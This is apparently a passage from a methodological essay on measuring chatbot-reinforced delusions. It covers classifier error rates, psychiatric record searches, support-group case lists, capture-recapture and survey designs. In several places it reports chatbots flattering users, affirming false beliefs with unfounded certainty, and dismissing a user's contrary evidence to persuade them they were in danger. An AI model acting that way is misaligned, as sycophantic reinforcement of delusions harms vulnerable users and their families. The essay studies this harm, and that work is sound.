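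By the same arithmetic, a classifier with a specificity of 99.93% would flag 0.07% of users, the figure OpenAI reported, even if none of them had psychosis or mania. Some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users certainly have these conditions, but without a measured specificity, we can't tell whether 0.07% is too high or too low.

Reading a sample of the flagged conversations is safer than assuming a specificity. If clinicians read the logs of 500 of the 1,450 flagged users, chosen at random, and confirm 155 cases, then about 31% of the flags are correct, give or take 4 percentage points, or roughly 450 true cases among the flagged users, give or take 60. The reliability of this estimate is limited by how well the clinicians agree with one another, and their agreement may be moderate.

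Missed cases are much harder to count. In the example, the classifier misses 50 users among the 998,550 it clears, or one in about 20,000. Reading the logs of 10,000 cleared users would most likely reveal none of the missed cases. Clinicians could instead read borderline cases, such as messages that Gemini scored just below the cutoff. A company could also test its classifier on logs from people known to have had delusions, such as the 18 users whose transcripts *DelusionEval* draws on. Those cases are severe, though, so the classifier would probably miss a larger share of milder ones.

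### Fiction and claims that may be true

A thriller writer and a man who believes he is under surveillance can type the same sentence. Sharma and colleagues exclude role-play only when users know that they are role-playing. Moore and colleagues revised their instructions many times to help Gemini distinguish role-play from sincere statements. Mistakes are still likely, especially when a model sees only four messages at a time, because the user may have written "let's start a novel" 200 messages earlier.

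Excluding all fiction would avoid many false alarms but would also miss delusions that begin as fiction. One of Moore and colleagues' participants discussed science fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that they were a character with supernatural powers. Another wrote stories about cosmology and eventually identified the chatbot as one of the mystical beings in them. Raters should look for the point at which the story begins to affect the user's life outside it. For example, a novelist might begin by asking what a secret agent would do next and later cancel her lease because the agent told her to.

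A claim can also be sincere, alarming and true. Sharma and colleagues told their classifier to judge claims by current scientific and expert consensus. That works well for a claim that 5G towers cause COVID, but there is no expert consensus on whether a particular woman's ex-husband is tracking her car. Some users in the study described domestic violence, including strangulation, so a classifier will process reports of both real and imagined persecution. A language model may also misclassify news from after its training cutoff as fantasy.

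Deciding whether a user's belief is false may take outside evidence, but a transcript can show whether the chatbot had good grounds for its confidence. If the chatbot wrote that it was "100% certain" that a stalker had caused a technical glitch, it created a potential for harm even if the stalker exists. When raters judge whether the belief itself is false, they should be able to answer "cannot tell". Suppose that, of 100 flagged conversations, 40 contain a clearly false belief, 10 a true one, and 50 a belief that nobody can check. The share with a false belief is between 40% and 90%, and the study should publish both figures.

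### Harm outside the conversation

Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation on its own, but delusions can develop over many. Half of the conversations in Moore and colleagues' logs had no more than about 14 messages, while one participant had 984 conversations over 583 days. A user might have three conversations that each look fairly harmless alone, asking on Monday whether numbers can change over time, on Wednesday for help with a letter to a security agency, and on Friday how to manage on three hours of sleep.

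OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a partial solution. A model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations, which ChatGPT can use if a serious danger arises later. In OpenAI's own tests, the notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so the model probably wouldn't write one about a belief about broken encryption. OpenAI keeps the notes only for a limited time and uses them to improve replies, not to count cases.

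Even a complete log may not show everything the user saw. ChatGPT stores a conversation as a branching tree, and a user who edits a question or asks for a new reply creates another branch. Moore and colleagues had to choose one branch from each tree for their analysis. If a user had rejected three skeptical replies before accepting a flattering one, the skeptical replies could have disappeared from the data, along with the evidence that the user had sought agreement.

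Some harm never appears in a log. A man may quit his job without mentioning it to the chatbot, or realize weeks later that he was wrong and never return to the chatbot. People also use more than one service. Google's records would include the half hour in which Gemini helped Brooks give up his theory, but not the three weeks of conversation on another service that came before it.

Sharma and colleagues say that their rates of actual harm are probably lower bounds, because users may never report harm to the chatbot. But the classifier's false alarms inflate the rates, and nobody has measured whether they outnumber the unreported cases.

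### What privacy prevents

Researchers could reduce many of these problems by linking and reading all of a user's conversations. But a linked record of someone's delusions is about as sensitive as a psychiatric file, and the user never agreed to a psychiatric assessment. The record may also describe relatives who don't know it exists. In the example of a million users, about 1,000 people would have a file wrongly suggesting that they were delusional. Some users might respond by hiding their beliefs from the chatbot, which would make the harm harder to detect.

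To protect users' privacy, Sharma and colleagues saw only descriptions of groups of conversations. These descriptions were not always accurate, and nobody could check the flagged cases individually. The researchers tested their classifier on conversations that users had rated, then applied it to a random sample of conversations, most of which users had probably not rated. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the study had to use rated ones to look for trends over a year.

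Moore and colleagues relied on consent. Users or their relatives provided whole logs, software replaced names, email addresses and phone numbers with invented ones, and the researchers will not publish the logs in full. This approach let them read people's histories closely. But removing names does not always hide a person's identity, because anyone who has read about Brooks would recognize a log about "chronoarithmics".

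Moore and colleagues want companies to give independent researchers anonymized records, including borderline cases, through secure repositories. Before anything has gone wrong, a company could also ask a random sample of users to let an outside team link each person's conversations for six months. The team would publish only totals and then delete the links. People who accept may differ from those who refuse, but the company could compare the two groups' hours of use without reading anyone's messages.

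### Signs that need no admission

Some signs of trouble appear in a log even if the user is delighted with the chatbot:

| Sign | What to count | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating claims | New enemies, powers or discoveries that the user adds to the belief each week | A novel, or a research project that is going well |
| Reported actions | Letters sent, money spent, or jobs and relationships ended because of the belief | The belief is true, or the user is exaggerating |
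| Dismissal of doubters | Objections from other people that the user or the chatbot explains away | The doubter is mistaken or abusive |
| Night-time use | Nights with messages between 2 a.m. and 5 a.m., compared with the same user's earlier months | Night shifts, travel or a new baby |

Sharma and colleagues found that the potential to distort beliefs usually grew during a conversation, while the potential to distort value judgments or actions usually stayed the same. They used a model to judge this from descriptions of groups of conversations, and nobody has confirmed it by following individual users. To do that, researchers could list the claims a user treats as true in the first tenth of a log and make a second list for the last tenth. Raters could then judge which list is more extreme without knowing which came first.

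Reported actions are the easiest of the four to check against other records. In the Claude conversations, users filed documents, moved house and confronted supposed conspirators. Dismissal of doubters is harder to detect automatically, because Moore and colleagues tested only one code for it and that test had no positive examples. People should read those passages themselves. In one of the 19 logs, a user who thought the chatbot was sentient showed it articles and accounts from acquaintances that suggested otherwise. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that their discovery had put them in danger.

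Checking night-time use requires only timestamps and the user's time zone, so nobody has to read the messages. But eight of the 19 logs had no dates, because participants had sent them as PDF or Word files. A baseline should often be available, because the median length of chatbot use was 12 months in the 64 Human Line accounts that gave a figure. Late-night use should not be a requirement, however. Morrin and colleagues found loss of sleep in only 15.7% of the accounts, although some people may not have thought to mention it.

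Requiring a second sign can make flags much more reliable. Suppose the company in the earlier example checks its 1,450 flagged users for one of these signs, and the check keeps 90% of the true cases and clears 95% of the false ones. That leaves 405 true cases and 50 false ones, so 89% of the remaining flags are correct. But this assumes the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If many of the false flags are novelists, their stories will also escalate and they may write at night. If the check therefore clears only half of the false flags, 500 of them remain and only 45% of the remaining flags are correct. Novelists are much less likely to send their characters' warnings to a real security agency, so clinicians should start with the users who report actions like this.

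## Counting cases through clinics and support groups

Hospital files can include events that chat logs leave out, such as an arrest or a month on a psychiatric ward. Two research teams have searched psychiatric records for patients whose chatbot use may have harmed them, and a support group has collected cases from users and their families. All three counts are small and include only people whose trouble someone noticed, linked to a chatbot and recorded.

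### Two searches of psychiatric records

Zachary Bergson and colleagues work at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where clinicians had noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI. The team released its study first as a preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, and then in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. It covers 215,712 patients who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, in about 578,000 visits. The researchers searched the records for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", then dropped those that had nothing to do with AI and those in which the primary diagnosis did not include psychosis. That left 187 visits by 73 patients. Three raters read the notes and sorted the patients into groups:

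| Group | Patients | In a first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| "AI psychosis": chatbot use had worsened the symptoms | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Neutral chatbot use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| Delusions about AI, with no record of chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |

The raters also classified the chatbot's role in the 28 cases of "AI psychosis". In 18 it was an "amplifier", which reinforced distorted ideas the patient already had. In six it was the object of the delusion, and in three it was a "catalyst" that set off symptoms in someone who had been well. Accounts of the paper differ on the last case. *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые* (Лищук, 2026) lists it as a "co-author" case, in which patient and chatbot develop a harmful story together, while *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) lists it as unclassified. Nobody has validated these categories clinically.

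The large share of first episodes may mean that people are especially vulnerable when psychosis begins. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, says in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) that such patients are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. But Lee points out that clinicians interview first-episode patients at greater length, and so may hear about their chatbot use more often. A man who has been in treatment for 15 years may use ChatGPT just as heavily without anyone asking him about it.

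The 28 patients with delusions about AI but no record of chatbot use make the total uncertain. Some had probably never used a chatbot, since delusions have long featured whatever technology was in the news. Others may have used one without telling anybody. The rate of "AI psychosis" among all patients would be 0.013% if none of the 28 were counted and 0.026% if all were. Even the higher figure leaves out patients whose notes never mention AI.

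In Denmark, Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of 53,974 patients who had contact with one region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked through 10.7 million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten misspellings of each, generated by ChatGPT. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen each read all 181, then discussed their disagreements. They judged that the notes on 38 patients were compatible with harm from chatbot use.

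The Danish definition of harm was much broader than the American one and included asking a chatbot about suicide methods, counting calories obsessively with its help and using it for compulsive checking. Delusions were the largest category, with 11 patients, or 0.020% of everyone treated. That is close to Vanderbilt's 0.013%, but the similarity only weakly supports either figure because both searches depended on what clinicians happened to write down.

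Neither team interviewed relatives, so a mother's account of her son's nights with ChatGPT could count only if a clinician had put it in the notes. Future studies of clinical records should report who first mentioned the chatbot in each case. If it was usually a relative, patients who had no relative to mention it are probably missing from the count.

### From harm to a hospital record

A harmed user appears in such a study only after passing several filters. In this invented region, 500 of a million chatbot users hold a delusion that a chatbot has reinforced:

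| Filter | Share who pass | People left |
|---|---|---|
| The user seeks care, or someone else brings him | 20% | 100 |
| A clinician asks about chatbots, or hears about one | 30% | 30 |
| The clinician writes it down | 80% | 24 |
| The search finds the note, and the raters recognize the case | 75% | 18 |

The published count would be 18, less than 4% of the true number. If clinicians started asking more often, so that 60% of cases passed the second filter, the count would double to 36 even though the number of people harmed had not changed.

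The first filter depends most on insight, because someone who thinks he has made a great discovery has no reason to see a psychiatrist about it. He usually arrives because a relative or the police intervened. Allan Brooks's therapist did not think he was psychotic. If that therapist had worked at Vanderbilt, Bergson's team would have dropped Brooks's record because it lacked a psychosis diagnosis. Jacob Irwin, who spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals, would have been much more likely to be counted.

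The Danish figures suggest that the second and third filters remove many people. Only about one patient in 430 had a note mentioning a chatbot, over almost three years in which ChatGPT became one of the most widely used products in the world. Clinicians did not ask about chatbots systematically, and they are more likely to record worrying use than unremarkable use. The 38 possible cases among the 126 patients therefore do not mean that chatbots harm 30% of the patients who use them.

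The choice of search terms also affects the count. The Danish team did not search for Gemini, Claude or Character.AI. Both searches would have missed a note that a patient "talks to Lawrence all night" (Lawrence was Brooks's name for ChatGPT) unless the note also mentioned AI.

Filters can also change over time and create a trend. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the rise in Danish notes about harmful chatbot use to greater awareness among staff. At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. But the months after the release make up 57% of the study period, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases there. Growing chatbot use and greater awareness among clinicians could account for some or all of the other eight.

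Psychiatrists disagree about what the low counts mean. When John Torous began reading about "AI psychosis" in the news, he expected a wave of patients in his clinic, but according to the Harvard Gazette it never came. Østergaard thinks the Danish cases are only "the tip of the iceberg". Both could be right, because Torous's experience is decent evidence against there being large numbers of people ill enough to need emergency care, but weak evidence about people who never go to a clinic.

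A hospital could cheaply estimate how many cases its ordinary notes miss. For two randomly chosen months, it could ask every new patient, and with permission a relative, what the patient uses chatbots for and whether a chatbot has told the patient anything important. If this found ten cases per 1,000 patients and ordinary notes from the months before showed two per 1,000, the notes would be missing about four in five cases. Sheffield already wants psychiatrists to ask about AI use regularly. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford that will compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, which could also reveal chatbot use that clinicians missed.

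### Why a rate among patients is not a rate among users

Vanderbilt's 0.013% looks reassuring next to OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Read literally, the comparison would mean that these problems are five times as common among ordinary ChatGPT users as among psychiatric patients, which is absurd. The two figures measure different things:

| | Vanderbilt | OpenAI |
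|---|---|---|
| Out of whom | Everyone who received mental health care, whether or not they used a chatbot | Everyone who used ChatGPT |
| Over what period | More than three years | One week |
| What counts | Psychosis that raters thought a chatbot had worsened | Possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the chatbot's role |
| Who detects it | Clinicians, then three raters | Automated analysis of conversations |

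Dividing by the number of patients can also mislead, because the rate can fall as a clinic grows even if the harm stays the same. If the clinic in the invented region treats 50,000 people, its 18 recorded cases give a rate of 0.036%. If it then opens a large service for attention disorders and takes on another 50,000 patients, none of them harmed by a chatbot, the rate falls to 0.018%.

The 38 Danish patients are 0.07% of those treated, the same percentage as OpenAI's, but the match can mislead because the Danish count includes people with eating disorders and compulsions and covers almost three years. Olsen and colleagues warn against reading their result as a rate of harm among patients, let alone among users.

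### What the Human Line's list can signal

Families often look for help outside the clinic. According to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, chatbot users and especially their relatives have been writing to Østergaard since 2023. Many now contact the Human Line Project, which Etienne Brisson founded in 2025 after a court ordered a weekslong hospital stay for someone close to him.

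Dupré's *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions* reported in late 2025 that the project had collected nearly 250 claims of harm. The project's online support group had grown from four people to nearly 200, but its membership is not a count of cases because it includes some clinicians and researchers. Morrin and colleagues analyzed 185 accounts taken from the 237 responses that the project's web form had received by February 2026. The earlier total of nearly 250 claims is higher than the number of form responses, so it probably includes cases that arrived by other routes, such as Brisson's private messages to people on Reddit.

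The list depends heavily on publicity. Chad Nicholls, a software engineer, believed for months that he and ChatGPT were teaching other AI models to feel empathy. He contacted Brooks after seeing him on CNN and recognizing ChatGPT's phrases. A popular television segment can therefore sharply increase reports even if the chatbots haven't changed.

People who still hold their beliefs are mostly missing from these counts. Brooks told Dupré that for every email from someone like Nicholls, he gets another from someone still in a delusion who insists that Brooks was right all along. Some people in that state once joined the support group and posted long, often AI-written messages about their theories. Moderators now meet applicants by video before letting them in. That protects the members, but it means the group would be a poor place to study people who deny being harmed.

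Drug regulators have a similar problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. They look for unusual patterns in these reports instead of calculating rates from them. For example, they compare the share of one drug's reports that mention a certain complaint with the share for other drugs. If 30 of 100 reports about one chatbot described mania, compared with 20 of 200 about its competitors, the share would be three times as high (30% versus 10%). That would justify testing the chatbot, although a news story linking it to mania could produce the same pattern.

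A list of cases can also reveal kinds of harm nobody thought to look for. Moderators told Dupré that delusions about scientific discoveries are sometimes easier to break than spiritual ones, because someone can prove them wrong. Researchers could test this without knowing how common either kind of delusion is.

The project also campaigns and has talked to lawmakers in the United States and Canada. Brooks is suing OpenAI. The campaigning and the lawsuit don't make the accounts false, but anyone who quotes the total should also say how many of the cases have been checked against logs or medical records.

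### Estimating the cases on neither list

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in the next catch. Epidemiologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, with overlapping lists of patients.

In another invented region, a clinic's list has 60 cases, a support group's has 50, and 10 people are on both. The group has therefore reached 10 of the clinic's 60 patients, or one in six. If it has also reached one in six of all affected people, its 50 cases are a sixth of the total, and the total is 300:

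estimated total = clinic list × group list ÷ people on both = 60 × 50 ÷ 10 = 300

The two lists together name 100 people, so the method implies that another 200 are on neither list. Because the overlap is so small, chance can change the estimate a lot. Seven matches would have given an estimate of 429, and 14 would have given 214.

The more serious difficulty is the assumption that being on one list makes a person neither more nor less likely to be on the other. The table shows what happens when it fails:

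| Situation | True total | Clinic | Group | Both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lists are independent | 300 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 300 |
| The clinic sends ten more of its patients to the group | 300 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 180 |
| Severe cases are much more likely to reach either list | 300 | 60 | 50 | 20 | 150 |
| The clinic sees people in crisis, the group mostly people who have recovered | 300 | 60 | 50 | 5 | 600 |
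| Another 700 people are affected, but nobody has noticed | 1,000 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 300 |

For chatbot delusions, the second and third situations seem likely, since a frightened wife may call both a doctor and a support group. The Human Line's screening has the opposite effect. A researcher would have to find out which effect is stronger, for instance by asking people on each list how they got on it. A third list, perhaps from the police, would help show whether two of the lists overlap more than they should.

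Adding more lists does not solve the problem in the last row. That row has the same numbers as the first, although the true total is more than three times as high. Capture-recapture estimates how many people the lists missed by chance, so it leaves out anyone who had no chance of being on them. A man who lives alone, keeps his job and is delighted with his discovery may be one of them.

The existing lists are unsuitable even for a rough estimate. Vanderbilt's 28 patients came to one medical center, while the Human Line takes reports from anywhere, so nobody could define the population being estimated. One match between those patients and the 185 accounts would give an estimated total of 5,180, and two would give 2,590. Nobody can look for matches anyway, because the shared accounts don't include names.

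A proper estimate would need a clinic and a support group that cover the same area and period and use the same definition of a case. Both could turn each person's name and birth date into a code and compare only the codes. They would have to allow for misspellings, because missing two of the ten true matches would raise the estimate from 300 to 375.

### Asking people about their acquaintances

Another method, network scale-up, uses a survey of the general public. Respondents say how many people they know who belong to some group, and researchers compare the answers with how many people the respondents know altogether. Researchers first used the method to estimate deaths in the 1985 Mexico City earthquake. It suits a harm that users do not recognize, because the affected person never has to answer a question.

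People can't list everyone they know, so researchers estimate the total by asking how many people they know in a group whose size is on record. If nurses make up 0.5% of adults and a respondent knows three, she probably knows about 600 adults. A survey of 2,000 respondents who each know 600 adults would cover 1.2 million acquaintances, counting anyone known to several respondents once for each. If the respondents reported 120 affected acquaintances, the estimated rate would be 0.01%.

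An estimate of 0.01% based on what acquaintances report would almost certainly be too low. James's friends knew he was excited about an AI project but didn't know he was trying to free ChatGPT from OpenAI. If only one in four acquaintances of an affected person knows about the belief, the estimate should be four times as high, or 0.04%. Isolated people also have fewer acquaintances who could mention them. If affected users know half as many people as average, the estimate doubles again, to 0.08%.

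Mistaken reports inflate the estimate. If 60 of the 2,000 respondents each counted a nephew who merely talks about ChatGPT too much, half of the 120 reports would be false. The question should therefore describe behavior and avoid the phrase "AI psychosis". It could read, "How many adults do you know who, in the past year, spent money, left a job or contacted officials because of a discovery, mission or threat that a chatbot told them was real?" That wording would miss people who lie awake worrying but do none of these things.

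Nobody appears to have published such an estimate for chatbot delusions. Researchers could start by asking people who have recovered how many of their acquaintances knew about the belief at the time. The answers would allow a rough correction for hidden cases, but it would probably be too small, because people whose delusions nobody noticed may be less likely to recover and join a study.

### What the law requires companies to count

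California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, regulates "companion chatbots", which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. From July 1, 2027, their operators must report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. They must also describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The office must post data from the reports on its website.

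The law requires a count of referrals but not of delusions, so Brooks's three weeks of talk about encryption and surveillance might have added nothing to the total. Because the total counts referrals rather than people, one user who receives 40 referrals adds 40 to it. A company that began offering help more readily would report a higher number, and might look more dangerous than a competitor that seldom offered any.

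Lee describes a proposal by Alexandre Hudon and Emmanuel Stip of the University of Montreal for a system more like the one for reporting drug side effects. Clinicians and families could then report a suspected case without waiting for the user to agree that anything had happened. These reports would still not give a rate of harm. The system would have to record the chatbot and its version, the dates of use, who noticed the problem, and whether anyone had seen the chat log to make reports comparable from year to year.

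## Combining sources that disagree

A complete file on Allan Brooks would contain incompatible opinions from Brooks, his brother, his best friend, a psychiatrist and a therapist. The facts behind these opinions conflict much less. Raters who have fixed their criteria in advance can settle each fact using the best source for it. The chat log shows what ChatGPT affirmed, his sent emails show what he did about it, and his colleagues can say when his work began to slip.

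A researcher studying thousands of users may have only a yes or no from each source, and needs a way to turn those answers into a count.

### Counting either report, or requiring both

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 heavy chatbot users have been harmed, and that each user has one informant. Self-report detects 30% of the harmed users and correctly clears 95% of the others. Informants detect 70% and clear 90%. Errors are independent within both the harmed and unharmed groups, meaning that a wrong answer from the user does not change the chance that the informant is wrong.

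The 30% is an assumption, but England's national mental health survey offers a rough parallel. In *Psychotic Disorder*, Brown, Liubertiene and colleagues report that among people whom clinical interviewers identified as having had a psychotic disorder in the past year, only 37% thought they had ever had one. The share may be lower among everyone with a psychotic disorder, because people were selected for that interview mainly based on their own answers about symptoms, medication and hospital stays.

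| User reports | Informant reports | Harmed | Not harmed | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Harm | 21 | 50 | 30% |
| No harm | Harm | 49 | 940 | 5% |
| Harm | No harm | 9 | 445 | 2% |
| No harm | No harm | 21 | 8,465 | 0.2% |

If the researcher counts everyone whom either source reports as harmed, she finds 79 of the 100 harmed users but also counts 1,435 unharmed users. Only 5% of the people she counts were harmed, and she would publish a rate of 15% when the true rate is 1%. If she counts only those whom both sources report as harmed, she finds 21 of the harmed users and counts 50 unharmed ones, so 30% of the people she counts were harmed. Her published rate would be 0.7%, which is close to the true rate only because the 50 false cases partly offset the 79 she missed.

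Researchers who combine parents' and teachers' reports of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) face the same trade-off. *Differential utility of teacher and parent–teacher combined information* recommends counting either report to catch milder cases and requiring both to identify severe ones. For a harm that reduces insight, requiring both reports could select mild cases instead. Suppose that half of the 100 harmed users are severe cases. Self-report detects 50% of the mild cases and 10% of the severe ones, while informants detect 50% of the mild cases and 90% of the severe ones. The overall sensitivities are still 30% and 70%. Both sources now report harm for about 17 of the harmed users, of whom only four or five are severe cases. Another 53 or so deny a harm that their informant reports, and about 40 of them are severe cases. A study that required both reports would therefore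 find mostly mild cases.

Suppose the researcher adds a third source, a reading of each user's transcript that detects 80% of harmed users and clears 90% of the others, again with independent errors. With the original figures, if she counts every user whom at least two of the three sources identify as harmed, she finds 67 of the 100 cases, and 26% of the users she counts are real cases. That is three times as many cases as she found by requiring both the user and the informant, with almost the same predictive value, because she can now count a user who denies harm if the other two sources indicate it.

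### A clinician's best estimate

A clinician can also judge all the evidence together instead of applying a rule. Bucci and colleagues used an interview with schizophrenia patients that works this way. The clinician scores the patient's interview and the informant's separately, then gives a composite score based on both and on any other records. All three scores are kept on file, so anyone can check later whether the composite was closer to the patient's score or the informant's.

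A good clinician can notice details that a rule doesn't cover. For example, if a sister heard about the missed shifts only from the user, her report and his count as one piece of evidence. But clinicians can weigh the same evidence differently. The pairs who read the Human Line accounts for Morrin and colleagues disagreed about delusions in 29% of them. A clinician who expects poor insight may also discount every denial.

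A best estimate is a poor standard for testing the sources that went into it. If the clinician relied mainly on informants, informants will appear very accurate. To measure how accurate they are, a researcher needs a judgment made without their reports.

### The users who deny a harm that others report

The most difficult group in the example is the 989 users who deny harm that an informant reports. It contains 49 of the 100 true cases, more than any other group, but the other 940 users are unharmed. Counting all 989 as hidden victims gives almost ten times the true number of harmed users, while accepting every denial misses about half of the true cases.

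The user's denial is again only weak evidence against harm. Of the 1,060 users whose informants report harm, 6.6% were harmed, and the share falls only to 5% among those who deny it. Believing either the user or the informant in every case would not separate the 49 deniers who were harmed from the 940 who were not, so the researcher has to examine these users before she counts any of them.

### Screening everyone, then examining some

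Psychiatric researchers have long used two-phase surveys for conditions that are expensive to diagnose. Everyone answers a cheap screening questionnaire, and clinicians interview a sample chosen partly on the basis of the answers. Dunn, Pickles and colleagues (1999), in *Two-phase epidemiological surveys in psychiatric research*, explain the calculation with an invented survey of 100 people, 30 of whom screen positive. Clinicians interview 15 of the 30 and find 11 cases. They also interview 14 of the 70 who screened negative and find 4 cases. Each interviewed person then counts for everyone he represents, which is two people in the positive group (30 ÷ 15) and five in the negative group (70 ÷ 14):

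estimated cases = (11 × 2) + (4 × 5) = 42 of 100

If the researchers had assumed that everyone who screened negative was well, they would have reported 22 cases instead of 42. The English survey makes this assumption for psychosis, even if an interviewer examining someone for another condition finds a psychotic disorder. *Psychosis prevalence and physical, metabolic and cognitive co-morbidity* describes an Australian survey that interviewed 164 people who had screened negative as well as 1,825 who had screened positive. Dunn and colleagues accept the assumption only where outside evidence makes it safe, such as full marks on a memory test in a study of dementia. Two people saying that a chatbot user is fine is much weaker evidence than full marks on a memory test.

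For the 10,000 heavy users, the design could look like this:

| Answers in the first phase | Users | Interviewed | Each counts for | Cases found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User and informant disagree | 1,443 | All | 1 | 58 |
| Both report harm | 71 | All | 1 | 21 |
| Neither reports harm | 8,486 | 849, chosen at random | 10 | 2 |

The estimate would be 58 + 21 + (2 × 10), or 99. But the random sample could easily contain no cases or as many as five, so the estimate could range from 79 to 129. Interviewing a quarter of the last group instead of a tenth would reduce this uncertainty by about 40%, but would require nearly 1,300 more interviews. Dunn and colleagues warn that two-phase surveys often save little, especially if screening costs more than half as much as an interview. Finding an informant for every user is expensive, but the savings grow as the condition gets rarer, and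 at 1% they are likely to be worthwhile.

Interviewing only the people whose sources disagree can make both sources seem to detect a larger share of harm than they do. Laboratories have evaluated new tests in a similar way, using a third test only where the new one and the old one conflict. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) shows that this usually makes the new test look better than it is. In the example, the researcher would find the 58 cases among users whose sources disagree, accept as cases all 71 users whom both sources report as harmed, and report 129 cases. She would conclude that self-report detects 62% of harm when it actually detects 30%, and that informants detect 93% when they actually detect 70%.

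The raters who decide each case should not know who reported what. One way to do this is to have an interviewer talk to the user, read the log with his permission, and write a list of dated facts that leaves out who supplied each fact and whether the user thinks he was harmed. Two raters who have met nobody in the case then apply the criteria independently. They also should not know which row of the table the user came from. The blinding won't be perfect, because raters will be able to guess the source of some facts. For example, only someone in the house could have seen the user pacing the kitchen at 3 a.m.

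Rater errors matter most in the random sample, where each apparent case counts ten times. If the raters wrongly find harm in 2% of unharmed users, they add about 29 false cases among the 1,514 users whom at least one source reported. They also find about 17 more in the random sample, which add about 170 to the estimate. The total would be roughly 300 instead of 100. A second pair of raters should therefore check every apparent case in the random sample before it is counted ten times.

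Statistical software can also make the result look too certain. In a survey in Verona, 1,558 people answered a questionnaire and researchers interviewed 250 of them. Dunn and colleagues estimated that 56% had a psychiatric disorder, with a 95% confidence interval of 47% to 64%. A common program gave an interval of 53% to 58% because it counted each weighted interview as several real ones.

### When people refuse the interview

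In the 2023/4 English survey, 678 people met at least one of the criteria for a psychosis interview, but interviewers examined only 276 of them (41%). A quarter had refused any further contact, and others refused later or could not be reached. Brown and colleagues' main estimate gives extra weight to examined people who resemble those who were missed. Their alternative estimate counts an unexamined person as a probable case if they met two or more of the screening criteria. For three surveys combined, the main estimate is 0.5% of adults and the alternative is 0.8%, so the treatment of missing interviews changes the result by more than half.

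Weighting can correct only for differences that researchers have measured. In an American survey, *Mental and Substance Use Disorders Prevalence Study*, 4,732 people completed both a screening questionnaire and a clinical interview, and 8,043 completed only the questionnaire. The two groups differed significantly on 10 of 19 screening measures. Leaving out the people without an interview would have shifted the results by 1.7 percentage points on average, and by more than 6 points on two measures. The researchers used the screening answers to adjust for this. Weights based on screening answers could not distinguish between two male chatbot users who gave the same answers and had equally worried sisters, even if one refused the interview because he was busy and the other because a chatbot had told him that researchers were watching him.

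A study should therefore publish its estimate under several assumptions. Suppose that 600 of the 989 users who deny a reported harm agree to an interview, and 30 of them (5%) turn out to be harmed:

| Share harmed among the 389 who refuse | Estimated cases among all 989 |
|---|---|
| 5%, the same as those who agreed | 49 |
| 10% | 69 |
| 20% | 108 |

The researcher can narrow this range without pressing anyone. At the start of the study, she can ask users whether raters may read their logs if they later decline an interview. She can also compare users who accepted the first invitation with those who accepted only the third invitation. If 4% of the first group and 9% of the second were harmed, the share among those who never accepted is probably higher than 5%.

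People who never join the study are a bigger problem, because nobody has their screening answers. Ridout, Keyes and colleagues report in *Methods* that only 29.4% of households approached for the English survey took part in 2023/4, down from 57% in 2014.

### What averages and differences hide

Some studies ask for ratings instead of a yes or no. The user and a relative might each rate the harm from 0 to 10, and the researcher might combine the two ratings by averaging them or by subtracting one from the other. Both methods discard information:

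| User's rating | Relative's rating | Average | Relative minus user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 4 | −8 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The first three users have the same average, but the first may resemble Brooks in May 2025, the second has a modest problem that both people recognize, and the third may be frightened by something he read about "AI psychosis". The second, fourth and fifth users have the same difference, but their reported harm ranges from none to severe.

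Many studies of insight use difference scores anyway, and test whether a larger gap between two people's reports goes with worse outcomes. Laird and De Los Reyes (2012), in *Testing Informant Discrepancies as Predictors of Early Adolescent Psychopathology*, show why the answer can mislead. They asked 218 children, most of them 11 years old, and their mothers about matters such as how often the child broke rules. The children also reported their own antisocial behavior. The children's reports of rule-breaking had a correlation of 0.60 with antisocial behavior, the mothers' reports had a correlation of 0.25, and the difference between the reports had a correlation of 0.37. That looks like evidence that disagreement matters. But the last figure follows entirely from how the two reports behave separately:

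(0.60 × 0.77 − 0.25 × 0.60) ÷ 0.84 = 0.37

The 0.77 and the second 0.60 are the standard deviations of the children's and mothers' reports, and 0.84 is the standard deviation of the difference. The correlation is positive because the children's reports predicted the outcome better and varied more. If both reports had varied equally and predicted the outcome equally well, the correlation would have been zero, no matter how often the children and mothers disagreed.

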